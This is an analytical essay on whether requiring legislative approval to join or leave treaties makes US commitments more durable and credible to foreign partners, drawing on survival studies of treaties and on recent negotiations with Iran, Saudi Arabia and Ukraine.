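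Suppose two states each consider 100 agreements. The yearly risk of exit is 2% for 60 of them and 20% for the other 40. The first state has no domestic check on joining and joins all 100. The second needs legislative approval to join, and it joins all 60 safer agreements but only 10 of the risky ones. Both executives can leave agreements whenever they like.

| | State without an entry check | State with an entry check |
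|---|---|---|
| Agreements joined | 100 | 70 |
| Expected to remain in force after ten years | 53 | 50 |
| Share remaining | 53% | 72% |

The second state looks much more dependable because its legislature kept it out of 30 agreements, about three of which would have lasted. The legislature has not prevented any exits, so a researcher who compared the two records would be wrong to credit the difference to restraint on exit.

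A foreign partner might still find the record useful. If a state that needs legislative approval to join an agreement does join, that approval is evidence that the agreement is one of the safer ones. But this benefit comes from the entry procedure, so a country that kept its entry rules and added a vote on exit could not expect the new vote to increase it.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Governments may add safeguards to the agreements they worry about most, so that protected agreements fail more often despite the protection. Leeds and Savun found that alliances requiring more military coordination in peacetime had a higher risk of violation, roughly double for each step on their three-level scale. They had predicted the reverse and had no clear explanation, but acknowledged that states might include such provisions when they most fear a breach. The same kind of selection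 could have hidden a real benefit of ratification in their data. If leaders sought ratification mainly for alliances they had doubts about, ratification would have to reduce violations just for those alliances to do as well as the others.

### From democracy to a veto on exit

Research on abrogation and leadership change gives moderate support to the idea that domestic institutions can make a state's commitments steadier. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a legislative vote on exit does so, because general measures of domestic checks can misclassify the rules on exit. The United States has many veto players on any ordinary index, but its presidents have mostly acted alone when withdrawing from treaties. A country with fewer checks overall may have a law that requires parliament's consent to withdraw. Researchers studying the effect of such a law would need to rank that country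 above the United States, although a general index ranks it below.

An exit vote could have a smaller effect than democracy, since it would add only one of a democracy's many constraints. It could also have a larger effect in a country like the United States, where the general constraints are strong but do not apply to withdrawal. None of these studies provides a number that could be used as the chance of consent or bypass.

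The evidence on whether domestic checks discourage states from joining agreements applies a little better to exit rules. Spilker and Koubi found that states were less likely to join when approval required a supermajority, but not when it required a simple majority, which suggests that modest legislative involvement need not keep a state out of agreements. However, they studied rules on entry. Requiring a vote on exit might deter a president from joining for a different reason, by limiting the president's own freedom to leave.

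Researchers could test this more directly by matching Verdier and Versteeg's survey of national treaty rules to records of exit, then comparing how often each country left existing agreements before and after it began to require parliament's approval for withdrawal. Because the country would have joined those agreements under the old rule, the comparison would remove much of the selection at entry. It would still have to account for countries that adopted the rule in response to an unpopular exit, when their governments might have been less inclined to leave anyway.

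The larger obstacle is that there are few exits to study. Spilker and Koubi mention that countries very rarely withdraw from environmental treaties they have ratified. Suppose a country has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving a given treaty each year, and requiring a legislative vote halves that chance. With 5,000 years of treaty membership under each rule, researchers would expect five exits without the vote and two or three with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

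## Whether US agreements approved by the Senate last longer

American presidents can make similar agreements either with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting or by an easier route. If Senate approval makes promises more dependable, treaties approved that way should last longer than other agreements. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) found that they do. A legislative veto on exit is unlikely to be the reason, because presidents have mostly ended both kinds of agreement alone.

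### Dating the end of an agreement

Nyarko used *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of the international agreements that bind the United States, and counted an agreement as over once it dropped off the list. An annual guide to the list records each year's removals. The guide also gives the document number that the Senate assigns to every treaty it receives, which distinguishes Article II treaties from executive agreements. The data cover 7,966 agreements made between 1982 and 2012, of which only about 400 (5%) were Article II treaties.

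By 2012, 20% of the agreements had ended, after 7.3 years on average. That average is a poor guide to how long agreements last because it leaves out the 80% still in force. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, includes those agreements too. An agreement made in 1995 and still in force in 2012 counts as having lasted at least 17 years. At each age, the method compares the number of agreements that ended with the number known to have lasted that long.

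Nyarko's main model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the risk that a baseline agreement ends at age t, and β measures how much a characteristic x, such as being a treaty, raises or lowers that risk. The risk can vary with age in any way, but the model assumes that being a treaty multiplies it by the same factor at every age. A statistical test gave no evidence against this assumption for treaties.

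Treaties might last longer because of who made them or what they cover, so Nyarko controlled for the president who signed the agreement, its subject, the partner country, divided government and the president's strength in the Senate. One measure of that strength multiplies the number of seats the president's party holds by how consistently its members vote together, then subtracts the equivalent figure for the opposition. Treaties lasted significantly longer in every version of the analysis.

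Nyarko estimates that an executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of ending by 2012, against 15% for a comparable treaty. Both percentages are probably too high, especially the first, because they appear to be cumulative hazards. A cumulative hazard adds up the risk of ending over the years and is not itself a probability. A cumulative hazard of 0.5 corresponds to a 39% chance of ending (1 − e^−0.5), and one of 0.15 to a 14% chance. An earlier version of the study reports probabilities of 40% and 14%, which supports this reading. The gap remains large after this correction, since a treaty's risk of ending at any given age was about 30% of an executive agreement's.

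These figures are for a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan, because those were the most common subject, partner and president in the data. Only 1% of defence agreements were treaties, so the estimate for the "comparable treaty" relies heavily on how long treaties on other subjects lasted.

*Treaties in Force* does not separate sole executive agreements from congressional-executive agreements. Earlier studies put sole executive agreements at 5% to 6% of the total. To check that these agreements did not cause the gap, Nyarko discarded up to 10% of the executive agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, and treaties still lasted longer.

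The timing of Congress's approval seems to matter more. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, reports that agreements Congress had authorised in advance tended to end sooner, while those it approved after negotiation may have lasted about as long as treaties. The comparison with treaties is tentative because very few agreements were approved after negotiation. If it is right, the important difference is whether an agreement needed a new vote in Congress or the president could make it under an existing statute, and the Senate's two-thirds threshold may add little.

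### Why a veto on exit does not explain the gap

Some scholars would have expected treaties to end sooner than congressional-executive agreements. Oona Hathaway argues that presidents will usually find it harder to withdraw on their own from a congressional-executive agreement than from a treaty. In *Rational Treaties*, Yoo (2011) argues that treaties signal commitment more strongly at the start because they take more political capital to approve, but that congressional-executive agreements offer stronger guarantees afterwards because a statute is harder to terminate.

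Nyarko's results do not directly refute this view, which applies best to agreements that Congress approved by a specific statute. Those agreements may have lasted about as long as treaties. The rules on exit may also have made little difference in this period. Nyarko cites work showing that 70% of a random sample of UN-registered agreements contain withdrawal clauses, which can let a president leave lawfully whatever form the agreement takes.

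Presidents could in practice leave either a treaty or an agreement authorised in advance without asking Congress, so the difference in how long the two kinds last probably comes from how they began.

### Paying for a Senate vote

Setear (2002), in *The President's Rational Choice of a Treaty's Preratification Pathway*, asks why presidents seek legislative approval when doing so risks delay, changes to the text and defeat. In his view, the Constitution, Congress and the courts do not constrain the choice. One answer is that seeking approval signals to other governments that the commitment is serious.

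Martin developed this idea into a formal signalling model in which the president knows whether the United States will comply over the long term, but its partners do not. If the Senate procedure is burdensome enough, only a president who intends to comply will seek approval, so partners can distinguish that president from one who does not intend to comply.

For example, suppose a partner makes concessions worth 2 a year in return for a treaty, and none in return for an executive agreement. A president who plans to honour the agreement for ten years gains 20, and one who plans to abandon it after three gains 6. If winning Senate approval subtracts 10 from these gains, only the first president will seek it, so the partner can trust a treaty. If it subtracts 4, both will seek it, and the partner cannot tell from the vote which president it is dealing with. If approval subtracts 10 but the concessions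 are worth only 0.5 a year, even the first president will not seek it, because ten years of concessions are worth only 5.

The last case illustrates Martin's main prediction, that presidents use treaties for agreements with high benefits. She tested it on 4,953 agreements made between 1980 and 1999. According to Nyarko, Martin treated an agreement as more valuable if it was multilateral or if the partner had a larger or richer economy. These measures predicted which agreements became treaties, while the balance of seats in the Senate did not.

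The balance of seats matters because, according to the rival evasion hypothesis, presidents use treaties when they have the votes and executive agreements when they do not. If so, the choice reveals little about their commitment. A study of agreements from 1943 to 1977 supported this hypothesis. But *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) found that presidents with more support in Congress were less likely to send treaties to the Senate. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that treaties take up Senate time that a president with a friendly Congress could use to pass other laws. Presidents therefore have to consider this lost time as well as the difficulty of finding 67 votes.

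Martin's test shows which agreements presidents submit to the Senate, but not whether the United States keeps them. Her measures of value are rough. For example, a multilateral agreement may become a treaty because senators insist on it rather than because the president wants to reassure other governments.

An early version of Nyarko's study tested the signalling theory by comparing how long agreements lasted. If a vote that is harder to win is a stronger signal, treaties should outlast executive agreements by more when the president is weak in the Senate. Treaties had a 73% lower risk of ending than executive agreements when the president was weak (coefficient −1.315) and a 69% lower risk when the president was strong (−1.171). The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary. The president's party held between 45 and 55 seats when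 most of the agreements were made, so a two-thirds vote was always hard to win.

Treaties may signal stronger commitment even if they are no harder to conclude than other agreements. Nyarko compares them to the "pinky promises" that children take more seriously than ordinary ones. If presidents have usually kept treaties for long-term commitments, partners will come to expect this, and later presidents will have a reason to preserve the distinction. He also warns that signalling can leave everyone worse off. Presidents may have to seek a Senate vote just to avoid looking uncommitted, and the total burden can exceed the value of the extra agreements that signalling makes possible.

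Neither version fully explains how an agreement lasts for decades after the president who sent the signal has left office. Broad support may explain the rest, since no president in this period could have won a two-thirds vote without senators from the other party. The next president is less likely to want to leave a treaty that both parties accepted.

### Different subjects, different forms

Treaties and executive agreements also cover different subjects. In Nyarko's data, 94% of extradition agreements were treaties, compared with 17% of human rights agreements and 1% of defence agreements. Treaties made up 20% of multilateral agreements, a higher share than with any single partner country. Among the countries that made the most agreements with the US, France, Italy and Germany had the most treaties.

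The pattern for extradition probably has little to do with signalling. Lawyers disagree about whether the United States can extradite someone under an executive agreement, so a president who wants the agreement to survive a court challenge has good reason to use a treaty. Extradition is also an ongoing need, so governments would have little reason to give such a treaty an early end date.

Controlling for subject removes much, but not all, of this problem. Nyarko combined 197 subjects into 38 categories, some of them very broad. Defence includes NATO and evacuation plans, and trade includes the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and agreements on wine. Within a category, presidents may still have used treaties for the arrangements they expected to last. However, adding the subject controls did not change the estimate much. Selection could explain the whole gap only if differences between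 agreements on the same subject mattered more than differences between subjects.

### Agreements that are meant to end

Intended duration is one difference that could matter that much. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, calls it the most important variable missing from the study. In her random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, negotiators had designed more than half to end. Among the 76 that involved the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term.

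Many of the executive agreements in Nyarko's data concern food aid, which Congress had authorised in advance. Koremenos describes four such agreements, each of them short, through which the United States and Taiwan kept cooperating between 1957 and 1967. Each new agreement adjusted the quantities and the list of goods as markets changed. Tobacco and tallow dropped out of some, but all four included cotton.

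This method can create a gap in durability where none exists. Suppose two programmes each run for thirty years without interruption, one under six consecutive five-year executive agreements and the other under a single treaty. Just before they finish, the list will show five endings for the first programme and none for the second.

A fixed term can even make a promise easier to believe. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement limited exports to keep prices stable. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large quotas, but many African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They could all accept the quotas for a few years because they knew they would negotiate again. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 agreement. Koremenos argues that each state had an interest in keeping the agreement while it lasted, and that the United States would probably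 not have joined an indefinite one.

The coffee agreement was itself a treaty, and it is no longer on the list. The convention against racial discrimination, a treaty with no end date, is still on it, yet Koremenos thinks the coffee agreement required a greater change in American policy. An agreement may last a long time just because it demands little. An agreement on advanced AI would probably need regular revision too, and replacing one version with the next would not make the United States a less reliable partner.

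Nyarko's partial answer is that an expiry date may itself reflect doubts about reliability. A government that distrusts its partner may agree only to a short term. But negotiators also choose short terms because prices or technologies will change, and the list doesn't show which motive applied. Koremenos shows that executive agreements are more often temporary by design but doesn't estimate how much of the gap this explains. Researchers could estimate this by comparing open-ended treaties with open-ended executive agreements and treating a renewed agreement as a continuing one.

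### What leaving the list means

Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, objects to using the list to measure reliability at all, because the list does not give the reason an agreement ended. The table applies his objection to the main possible reasons.

| What happened | Does the agreement leave the list? | Does it suggest that the United States is unreliable? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States withdrew | Yes | Yes |
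| The agreement expired on schedule | Yes | Disputed |
| The other party ended it | Yes | Very little |
| The parties replaced it with a new agreement | Yes | Very little |
| The United States broke it but remained a member | Often not | Yes |
| Everyone stopped using it | Often not | Unclear |

Only the first row shows the kind of American exit that matters for a legislative veto. The list can also fail to show that an agreement is not being carried out. Swaine calls the forgotten agreements that remain on the list "zombie pacts".

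Some of these errors may barely affect the comparison. If forgotten agreements are equally common among treaties and executive agreements, they will not make one type appear to last longer than the other. The same is true of delays in updating the list, which Nyarko notes affect all agreements. Replacement is a more serious problem. Swaine observes that presidents can renegotiate an agreement under existing statutory authority without returning to Congress, whereas a new treaty usually requires Senate approval again. Some treaties may stay in force simply because they are so hard to replace.

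### Who chooses a treaty, and why

According to the signalling theory, the president chooses the form of an agreement with foreign partners in mind. Swaine doubts that this is usually true. Supporters of the theory often cite the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty with the Soviet Union and the 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty with Russia, but in both cases it was US senators who demanded an Article II treaty. For the 2002 treaty, Russia had insisted on a binding agreement but not on a Senate vote. The Philippines did want the US Senate to approve an agreement on American military bases, but the United States resisted, and the Philippine Senate rejected the agreement anyway.

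If partners rarely ask for a Senate vote, they may not value it much as a signal. Senators are also more likely to insist on a vote when an agreement has large and lasting consequences. Important agreements would then become treaties and stay in force for a long time, even if the vote itself had no effect.

Taylor, a lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 2013 to 2018, describes a different kind of selection in *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*. Shortly before she arrived, the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities received 61 votes in favor and 38 against, short of the two-thirds it needed, after a homeschooling group campaigned against it. A second attempt, with thirteen witnesses and a carefully drafted resolution, also failed to win enough support.

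Committee staff then concentrated on obscure treaties that they expected to pass unanimously, and tried to keep outside groups from noticing them. The Senate approved seventeen, on matters such as extradition, maritime boundaries and fisheries. The one other treaty to reach the Senate floor, on Montenegro's entry into NATO, passed by 97 votes to 2. The Obama administration designed the Paris Agreement so that it would not need Senate approval, and made the Iran nuclear deal a nonbinding commitment. Taylor finds it ironic that narrow agreements received the most durable form while major ones depended on who held power.

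This is nearly the opposite of Martin's prediction that the most valuable agreements become treaties. Cohen suggests that presidents may be more willing to risk a Senate vote when ratification is a lower priority, and may use their own authority when they need an agreement quickly. Taylor's account begins just after Nyarko's data end, so it cannot explain Nyarko's results by itself. But if earlier Senates also favoured treaties that few people opposed, many of those treaties would have lasted in any legal form. A prominent and contested agreement, as one on AI might be, would not necessarily last as long just because the Senate had narrowly approved it.

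### Costly entry and costly exit

Treaties could last longer than executive agreements because they are harder to join (sunk costs) or because they are harder to leave (tied hands). Nyarko's estimates, spread evenly over thirty years, imply that an executive agreement had about a 1.7% chance of ending each year and a treaty about 0.5%. In the exit-risk model, difficult entry could explain the lower figure by reducing p, the chance that the executive wants to leave. Difficult exit could produce the same figure with p still at 1.7%, if the legislature approved only 30% of exits and the executive could not bypass it. Difficult entry is the better explanation because presidents did not, in practice, need anyone's consent to leave a treaty.

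Winning a Senate vote could make an agreement last longer by building support or giving it a special standing, or the vote could merely pick out agreements that already have broad support. Nyarko's controls cannot separate these effects. The difference matters to a president choosing a legal form, because submitting an agreement to the Senate should make it last longer only in the first case.

A difficult approval process also leaves the next president free to withdraw. The data end in 2012, before the first Trump administration withdrew from five Article II treaties. A partner worried about such a president would want to know how much a vote on exit would add to a vote on entry. Suppose presidents could not leave without Congress's consent and had a 30% chance of getting it. On the figures above, a treaty's chance of lasting thirty years would rise from 86% to 96%, and an executive agreement's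 from 60% to 86%. Those gains are upper limits, because many of the agreements that ended had expired or been replaced, which a vote on exit would not have prevented. The true gain is unknown, since the data contain few if any agreements that a president could leave only with Congress's consent.

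## Whether partners discount pledges that one leader can revoke

Requiring a legislative vote to leave a treaty can win concessions only if foreign governments care who can revoke a pledge. If they do, they should offer less for a promise that one leader can revoke than for the same promise when the legislature must approve the exit. Evidence for this discount could come from how governments treat a partner that has left a treaty, what they ask for before signing, and how people respond to hypothetical promises in survey experiments.

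### After a partner leaves

Schmidt's study, the largest of what follows an exit, uses the UN's public register of treaties to count ratifications and withdrawals for 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. Many withdrawals were cooperative, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together. Schmidt classifies 572 as unilateral exits, in which one state left while others remained members. Because one exit often prompts more, he concentrates on the 222 that came first.

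He measured cooperation by counting how many treaties a state ratified each year that the exiting state had already ratified. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined. He then compared members of the abandoned treaty with non-members, matching each member to as many as five outsiders with similar trade, power and past cooperation with the exiting state. The estimate is

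effect = change among members − change among matched non-members

A worldwide slowdown in treaty-making would reduce both changes equally, so it would not look like a reaction to the exit.

In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with that state, relative to non-members. For an average treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The gap was 5.3% after one year and peaked at 9.8% after four. The published article gives the same overall figure as the working paper, according to Schmidt's abstract.

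The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A simpler regression in the working paper's appendix implies a fall of only 2% to 3%, and with that method the effect is indistinguishable from zero for exits before 1980.

Non-members did not significantly change their behaviour, which is hard to explain with simple reputation theory. An exit is public, so if it reveals that a state is unreliable, every government should become warier of that state. Schmidt argues instead that exit damages relations with the remaining members, which experience the broken commitment directly and bear its costs. The effect was larger for exits by major powers and from treaties with many members. Leaving an economic or security treaty also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

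France's allies and the Soviet Union reacted differently when France withdrew in 1966 from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces. Allied officials were furious, even though President de Gaulle had signalled the withdrawal for years. When told that American troops had to leave France, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. The Soviet ambassador said that his country would happily sign a treaty with France. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until about the time of de Gaulle's death in 1970. The numbers had recovered by 1972.

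France was unusual in this respect. Across all the exits, the effect was about the same whether or not the exiting state later changed its leader, so a new president cannot count on escaping it.

These results show that countries suffer consequences for leaving, but not that partners discount revocable pledges. Schmidt does not compare exits that a leader ordered alone with exits that a legislature approved. A government may also cooperate less because it is angry, without thinking its partner is more likely to leave again. Researchers could get closer to an answer by grouping the 222 exits by each country's withdrawal rules. Members might react less strongly to an exit that a legislature had approved, because it was harder to arrange, or more strongly, because it showed that the rejection went beyond one leader.

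### What Iran asked for

In March 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating a nuclear deal with Iran, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke any agreement Congress had not approved. Iran's foreign minister dismissed the letter as propaganda and replied that revoking the deal would violate international law. Iran accepted the deal that July, and President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

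When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran wanted a guarantee against another US withdrawal. In February 2022 its foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, said that Iranian public opinion could no longer accept a head of state's word as a guarantee, the Oman Observer reported. He proposed that Western parliaments or their speakers, including the US Congress, declare their commitment in a political statement, which he suggested could satisfy Iran's demand (Sinaiee 2022, *Tehran Suggests US Congress Commits To JCPOA As A Guarantee*). According to Iran International, the administration maintained that a president could not speak for a successor and that no such guarantee would be binding. The talks failed to revive the deal.

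The statement Iran proposed would have had no legal force, so it could have reassured Iran only by showing what Congress wanted. In the exit-risk model, that is information about q, the chance that the legislature would approve an exit. Iran may have asked only for a statement because it knew it could not get a binding vote.

The next agreement followed a war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 17 June, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum of understanding (NPR, *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement*, 2026). It set a 60-day limit for negotiating a final deal, which the UN Security Council would then endorse in a binding resolution. According to News.gr (2026), Tehran had said it would seek the Council's approval because Iranians trusted neither the United States nor Israel. However, Trump had left the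 2015 deal even though the Council had endorsed that one too.

Congress had little say over the memorandum. Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) reported that senators of both parties wanted to review it under a 2015 law. That law bars the president from easing statutory sanctions for 30 days after Congress receives a nuclear agreement with Iran. The Treasury suspended oil sanctions after four days. The International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* concludes that the suspension appears to have broken the law. It also concludes that the president exceeded his authority by promising to end all American sanctions, and that the text does not make clear whether the memorandum is binding.

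In July, Iran's UN envoy warned that Iran would not consider itself bound by the memorandum if American violations continued, the state broadcaster reported (PressTV, *Iran UN envoy warns country won't be bound by MoU*, 2026). The two sides were still far from a final deal on 3 November, according to a senior Iranian official (Hafezi, *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts*, 2026), and American strikes were continuing.

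On 20 November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said that Iran wanted guarantees that Washington was serious before going further, and an agreement that would rule out another war. Trump called Iran's terms unacceptable, according to Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). By then Iran mainly feared another attack, and requiring a legislative vote to leave an agreement would not prevent one.

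### What Saudi Arabia and Ukraine asked for

Saudi Arabia wanted a defence treaty approved by the US Senate. In June 2024, US and Saudi officials said they were drafting one similar to the 1960 US–Japan security treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Saudi Agreements and Normalization with Israel*. The Biden administration was also pursuing a wider bargain in which Saudi Arabia would normalise relations with Israel.

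Saudi Arabia wanted a treaty largely because it feared that the next president might abandon a weaker commitment. Al Majalla's *Saudi Arabia scores ally upgrade in Washington* explains that an executive order would not satisfy the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, because any later president could undo it. Qatar had just accepted such an order, in which Trump promised to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. The Soufan Center (2025) also reported that the crown prince wanted something more permanent.

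The Saudi crown prince did not get a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Axios' *U.S. and Saudi Arabia working to finalize defense pact* (2025) reported that a treaty had almost no chance in the Senate, and its sources expected a pledge like the one Trump gave Qatar. In November 2025 Trump and the crown prince signed a Strategic Defense Agreement, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls historic. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the Saudis got most of what they wanted except the treaty.

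In August 2026 the administration sent Congress a 30-year agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation with the kingdom. Such agreements do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The defence treaty does not appear to have reached the Senate by late 2026.

Ukraine's request grew out of its experience with the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, under which it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia later invaded. Interfax-Ukraine's *USA positive about Ukraine's desire to vote on security guarantees in Congress* reported that President Zelensky contrasted the memorandum's "empty promises" with legally binding guarantees backed by a vote in Congress.

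In December 2025 an American official said the Trump administration was ready to send the Senate a text on security guarantees for Ukraine, based on Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause (Ukrainska Pravda, *US confirms it is ready to ratify security guarantees agreement for Ukraine*, 2025). A month later Zelensky said the document was completely ready and would go to Congress and Ukraine's parliament after signing (Kyiv Independent, *US security guarantees document is 100% ready, Zelensky says*, 2026).

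According to the Ukrainian site razomua.media, the US ambassador to NATO in February linked the delay in signing to unresolved questions about territory, while Zelensky wanted Congress to ratify the guarantees before he signed a peace deal. In June the House passed a bill to resume military aid, but it had little chance of passing the Senate, according to European Pravda's *How Congress overcame Trump's resistance* (2026). Congress does not appear to have voted on the guarantees themselves by late 2026.

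| Partner | What it asked for | What it had by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | In 2022, a political statement from Congress; in 2026, a Security Council resolution and guarantees against another war | A memorandum signed by the president, and no final deal |
| Saudi Arabia | A defence treaty approved by the Senate | A defence agreement short of a mutual defence treaty |
| Ukraine | Binding security guarantees approved by Congress | A draft text, apparently with no vote |

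All three wanted more than a president's word, and none had obtained a vote in Congress. They stand out because they asked, so they are not a representative sample. Swaine found that partners in earlier negotiations had seldom insisted on a Senate vote, and Qatar accepted an executive order. Partners probably care more about legislative backing when their security is at stake and they have already seen a promise fail.

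Neither Saudi Arabia nor Ukraine was a party to the Iran deal. If the American exit in 2018 influenced their requests, then outsiders do learn from other states' experience, and Schmidt's counts of multilateral ratifications may be too coarse to show it. A government could keep joining treaties alongside the United States while demanding stronger terms in its own negotiations with Washington.

### Survey experiments

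An experiment could isolate the effect of legal form, which diplomatic history cannot do. Researchers would describe the same promise to every respondent and vary only who had to approve it and who could revoke it. Few if any published experiments do this with foreign respondents.

Most related studies do not test whether partners trust a pledge less when one leader can revoke it. Experiments on leaving international organisations have tested what Americans think of their own country's exits. Research on polarisation and public opinion in allied countries varies how divided the parties are, but not the legal requirements for exit. The political scientist Sabrina Arias argues that American withdrawals mainly influence the leader's own supporters and leave global public support for cooperation largely intact. But people who support cooperation in general can still distrust a particular government's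 promise.

A useful experiment would vary the rules on entry and exit separately. Some respondents would read that a foreign leader made a promise alone, and others that the leader's legislature approved it. Half of each group would read that the leader could revoke the promise alone, and half that the legislature would have to consent. Respondents would then choose how much their own country should concede in return. Comparing their answers would show whether people value the effort of winning approval, the protection against exit, or both.

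The experiment should also vary whether the legislature is friendly or hostile to the agreement, to test whether respondents discount a hostile legislature's veto. Ideally the respondents would include diplomats and legislators, who know more about foreign politics than the public and would have to decide on real concessions.

### How a discount shows itself

In the earlier example, where each year of an agreement is worth 1 to the partner, raising the yearly risk of exit from 3% to 10% cuts the expected ten-year benefit from 8.5 to 5.9. Even if an exit causes no other loss, the most the partner should give in return for the agreement falls by 31%.

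A partner can respond to the risk of exit by spreading out its concessions instead of reducing them. Suppose the other state wants concessions worth 7 for a ten-year deal and has a 10% chance of leaving each year. A partner that made all the concessions at the start would expect to lose 1.1. If it instead conceded 0.7 at the start of each year, and stopped when the other state left, it would expect to concede 4.6 and receive benefits worth 5.9. The concessions would still total 7 if the deal lasted all ten years, so a researcher who compared only totals would miss the discount created by the schedule.

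The Iranian memorandum fits this pattern. The United States promised to begin lifting its naval blockade and to allow oil exports as soon as the parties signed. Iran agreed to restore shipping through the Strait of Hormuz within 30 days and to keep its nuclear programme unchanged during the talks, and it could later reverse either step. Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) notes that Iran could dilute its highly enriched uranium at home under inspection, although Washington had first demanded that it send the material abroad. Keeping it in Iran gave the country a hedge in case the deal collapsed.

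Saudi Arabia may have protected itself by keeping its pledge to invest in the United States vague. It raised the pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion, but the Council on Foreign Relations found its nature, timing and feasibility unclear. A government can slow a loosely defined investment programme if the other side fails to deliver. But large investment pledges are often vague for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that Saudi Arabia discounted American pledges.

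Ukraine has fewer options. It could not get its nuclear weapons back after 1994, and it might never recover territory it gave up in a peace deal. A partner that has to make an irreversible concession cannot make it in stages, so it has to ask for a stronger guarantee or insist on receiving the guarantee first. Zelensky did both and also sought European guarantees, which would reduce Ukraine's dependence on any one country.

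By the same reasoning, a government might hedge in an agreement on advanced AI by pausing large training runs, which it could later resume, but refusing to destroy chips or share technical secrets.

Fear of a successor does not always make a partner offer less. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018) models agreements made before an election as the starting point for any later renegotiation. In this model, expected turnover can cause negotiations to fail or make a deal more likely. For example, a partner that expects a tougher successor might concede more now to secure a better starting point.

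### Law, power and interests

A sceptic would say that partners respond to power and interests, and that the legal form of a pledge matters little. On this view, a state leaves a treaty because its interests have changed, and it would have cooperated less with the other members even if it had stayed.

Schmidt tested whether diverging interests were the cause by treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier. If they were, members should already have been joining fewer treaties with the exiting state before it left. In the main analysis, members were not doing so. But the test cannot rule out a sudden change, such as a new government that leaves a treaty and antagonises its members in the same year.

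Power explains much of what happened in the three negotiations. Iran won generous terms in a legally doubtful memorandum while it was disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia accepted a defence agreement that fell short of its request, presumably because even a revocable American pledge was better than none. No vote in Congress could guarantee Ukraine that a future president would risk war with Russia.

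Still, governments would have little reason to keep raising legal form if it meant nothing to them. Asking for a treaty requires little of them, so what they would give up to get one is a better measure of how much they value it. Washington tied the proposed Saudi treaty to normal relations with Israel. Al Majalla's *No US-Saudi defence treaty yet, but a good first step* reports that Riyadh would not agree to a permanent treaty without progress for the Palestinians. This refusal puts a rough upper limit on the treaty's value to Riyadh, but it does not show how much of that value came from legal form, because a treaty like Japan's would also have promised more than the agreement Saudi Arabia received.

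Law and interests are also hard to separate because a legislative vote is itself evidence of interests, showing a partner whether the people who may govern next support the agreement. This makes the Saudi request easier to understand. A Senate vote would have shown Riyadh that the pledge had support in both parties, but it would not have created a legal barrier to exit. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, although Al Majalla describes the treaty Riyadh sought as one that no successor could tear up with a signature. A partner that wanted a legal barrier would have to ask for a law requiring Congress's consent to withdraw, and none of the three governments is known to have done so.

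## Domestic implementing legislation and what survives withdrawal

A treaty partner that cannot get a law against withdrawal may still gain some protection from an ordinary domestic statute. Many agreements oblige a state to change its own law, such as by banning a chemical or cutting a tariff. If the legislature makes the change by statute, the new rule normally stays in force until the legislature repeals it, even if the executive ends the international duty by leaving the agreement. Companies still have to obey the rule, and the former partners may keep much of what the agreement gave them.

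In the United States, a bill to repeal a treaty's implementing legislation must pass both houses, which usually requires sixty senators to end a filibuster, and then needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A president who can withdraw from the treaty without Congress therefore still needs Congress to repeal the legislation.

The exit-risk model gives a rough value for this protection. A partner that gains 1 a year from an agreement with a 10% yearly risk of exit expects to gain 5.9 over ten years. Suppose the domestic rule survives an exit, Congress then has a 20% chance of repealing it each year, and the rule alone is worth as much to the partner as the agreement was. The expected gain rises to 8.2, close to the 8.5 that the strongest exit vote in the earlier example provides. If the rule alone is worth half as much, perhaps because inspections stop when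 membership ends, the expected gain is 7.0.

### Treaties that leave a statute behind

American courts can apply some treaties, called self-executing treaties, directly once the president has ratified them. Other treaties need a statute before courts can enforce them, as Hathaway (2008) explains in *Treaties' End*. For example, a treaty that requires public spending needs a statute because only Congress can appropriate the money. The Senate can also declare that a treaty is not self-executing, as it did in 1992 with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

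A self-executing treaty loses its domestic effect when the president withdraws, although it may look like a firmer promise than a treaty that needs a statute. A treaty that needs a statute is harder to bring into effect, because it requires majorities in both houses as well as two-thirds of the Senate, but the statute can remain in force after the United States leaves the treaty.

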